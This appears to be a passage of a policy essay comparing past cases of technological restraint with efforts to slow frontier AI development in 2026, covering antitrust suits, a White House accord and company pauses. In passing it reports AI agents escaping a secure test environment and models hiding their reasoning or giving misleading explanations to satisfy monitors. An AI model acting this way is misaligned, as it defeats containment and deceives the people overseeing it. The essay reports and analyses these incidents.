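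According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own and do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. But the July statement, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence of an illegal plan, says that no company can easily slow down alone. Competition law generally assumes that rivalry is good for customers, but in a race that endangers everyone, customers could benefit far more from an agreement to compete less than from a better chatbot.

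A court may find that the companies never agreed to anything, because public support for an essay is far from a contract. The threat of antitrust lawsuits could still discourage them from making a real agreement, since successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. If a year's slowdown made subscriptions worth $5 less a month to 50 million people, the loss would be $3 billion and the award could reach $9 billion. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said the companies could start without one.

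The government instead offered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it commits companies to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord is not legally enforceable, and none of these four commitments limits how fast anyone develops AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

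### What the companies have done so far

AI companies have shown some restraint. In late September, OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a secure test environment again and that it was pausing training for a second time, according to a headline carried by Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen its security. By November, Anthropic had also begun working with outside evaluators. These measures probably put the companies at some disadvantage, but each company decided for itself when to pause and resume.

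Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and that this makes its rivals race as well. Amodei admits that a company at the front speeds up the field, but argues that it also has more influence over how the others behave.

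On 24 November, the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says the report drew on accounts from more than two dozen people, some of whom wanted training to stop. They described models that concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

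Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees, but they are closer to the evidence than almost anyone else, and some had a financial reason to keep quiet. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price before trading opened that day, though other news may have contributed. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone caught developing it.

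### What the successes had in common

Restraint seems to have worked best when few actors could do the dangerous thing, outsiders could see violations, a cheap substitute existed, and people agreed about the danger.

| Case | Few actors | Visible violations | Cheap substitute | Agreed danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Yes | Partly, through publications | Waiting cost little | Enough for a short delay | Apparently held for seven months |
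| Montreal Protocol | Yes, among producers | Yes, in the air | Yes | Mostly | Held, apart from some cheating |
| Mirror life | Yes | Partly | Yes, for most uses | Mostly | Has held since 2024, but is untested |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Fairly few | No | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Yes, but some still wanted the weapons | The Soviet Union broke it |
| Gain-of-function research | No | Mainly where the government pays | Disputed | No | Held for projects it covered, with many exemptions |
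| Leading AI models | Yes, for now | Partly | No | No | A few temporary pauses |

Six well-known cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but the Soviet case suggests that a small number of actors and a widely recognised danger are not enough if nobody can see what they are doing. The Montreal Protocol had all four advantages, and its negotiators signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

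Biology lacks most of these advantages. Many laboratories can alter a virus, a small experiment leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and virologists disagree about which experiments are dangerous. Researchers can often study a weakened virus or a single protein instead, but the scientists who favour riskier work say that these substitutes cannot answer every question.

AI still has few leading developers, and they need large data centres that are easy to spot. But outsiders can't easily tell what kind of model a data centre is running, and cheaper training will increase the number of developers. A substitute for superintelligence may be the hardest thing to find. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell another refrigerant to the same customers. A company that gives up superintelligence could sell narrower systems for medicine or engineering, but its investors may be paying for the chance to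 own something that replaces all of those systems.

### Why the record is hard to read

A list of famous cases misses restraint that nobody recorded, such as when a biologist thinks of a dangerous experiment and decides not to run it. It also misses violations that nobody has discovered. If Pasechnik and later defectors had stayed home, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a great success in 1990.

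Some successes may also have been easier than they looked. Asilomar delayed experiments that turned out to be fairly safe, so a few secret violations would probably have done no harm. The moratorium on mirror life covers something nobody can make yet. We can learn little from either case about how people would behave if the forbidden work were feasible and extremely profitable.

Humanity's survival since 1945 is also, at best, weak evidence that institutions kept the risk of extinction low. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 80 years would have been about 92%. If it had been 1% a year, the chance would have been about 45%. Survival therefore seems to favour the lower figure by about two to one. Some philosophers reject even this modest inference, because nobody would be left to study the record if humanity had died out, while others accept it.

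We can learn more from near misses, because people survive to examine them. At Sverdlovsk, the wind carried the anthrax over the southern edge of the city instead of its centre, which probably saved many lives. The outbreak also ended by itself because anthrax rarely spreads between people. The same weapons programme was producing smallpox, which spreads from person to person.
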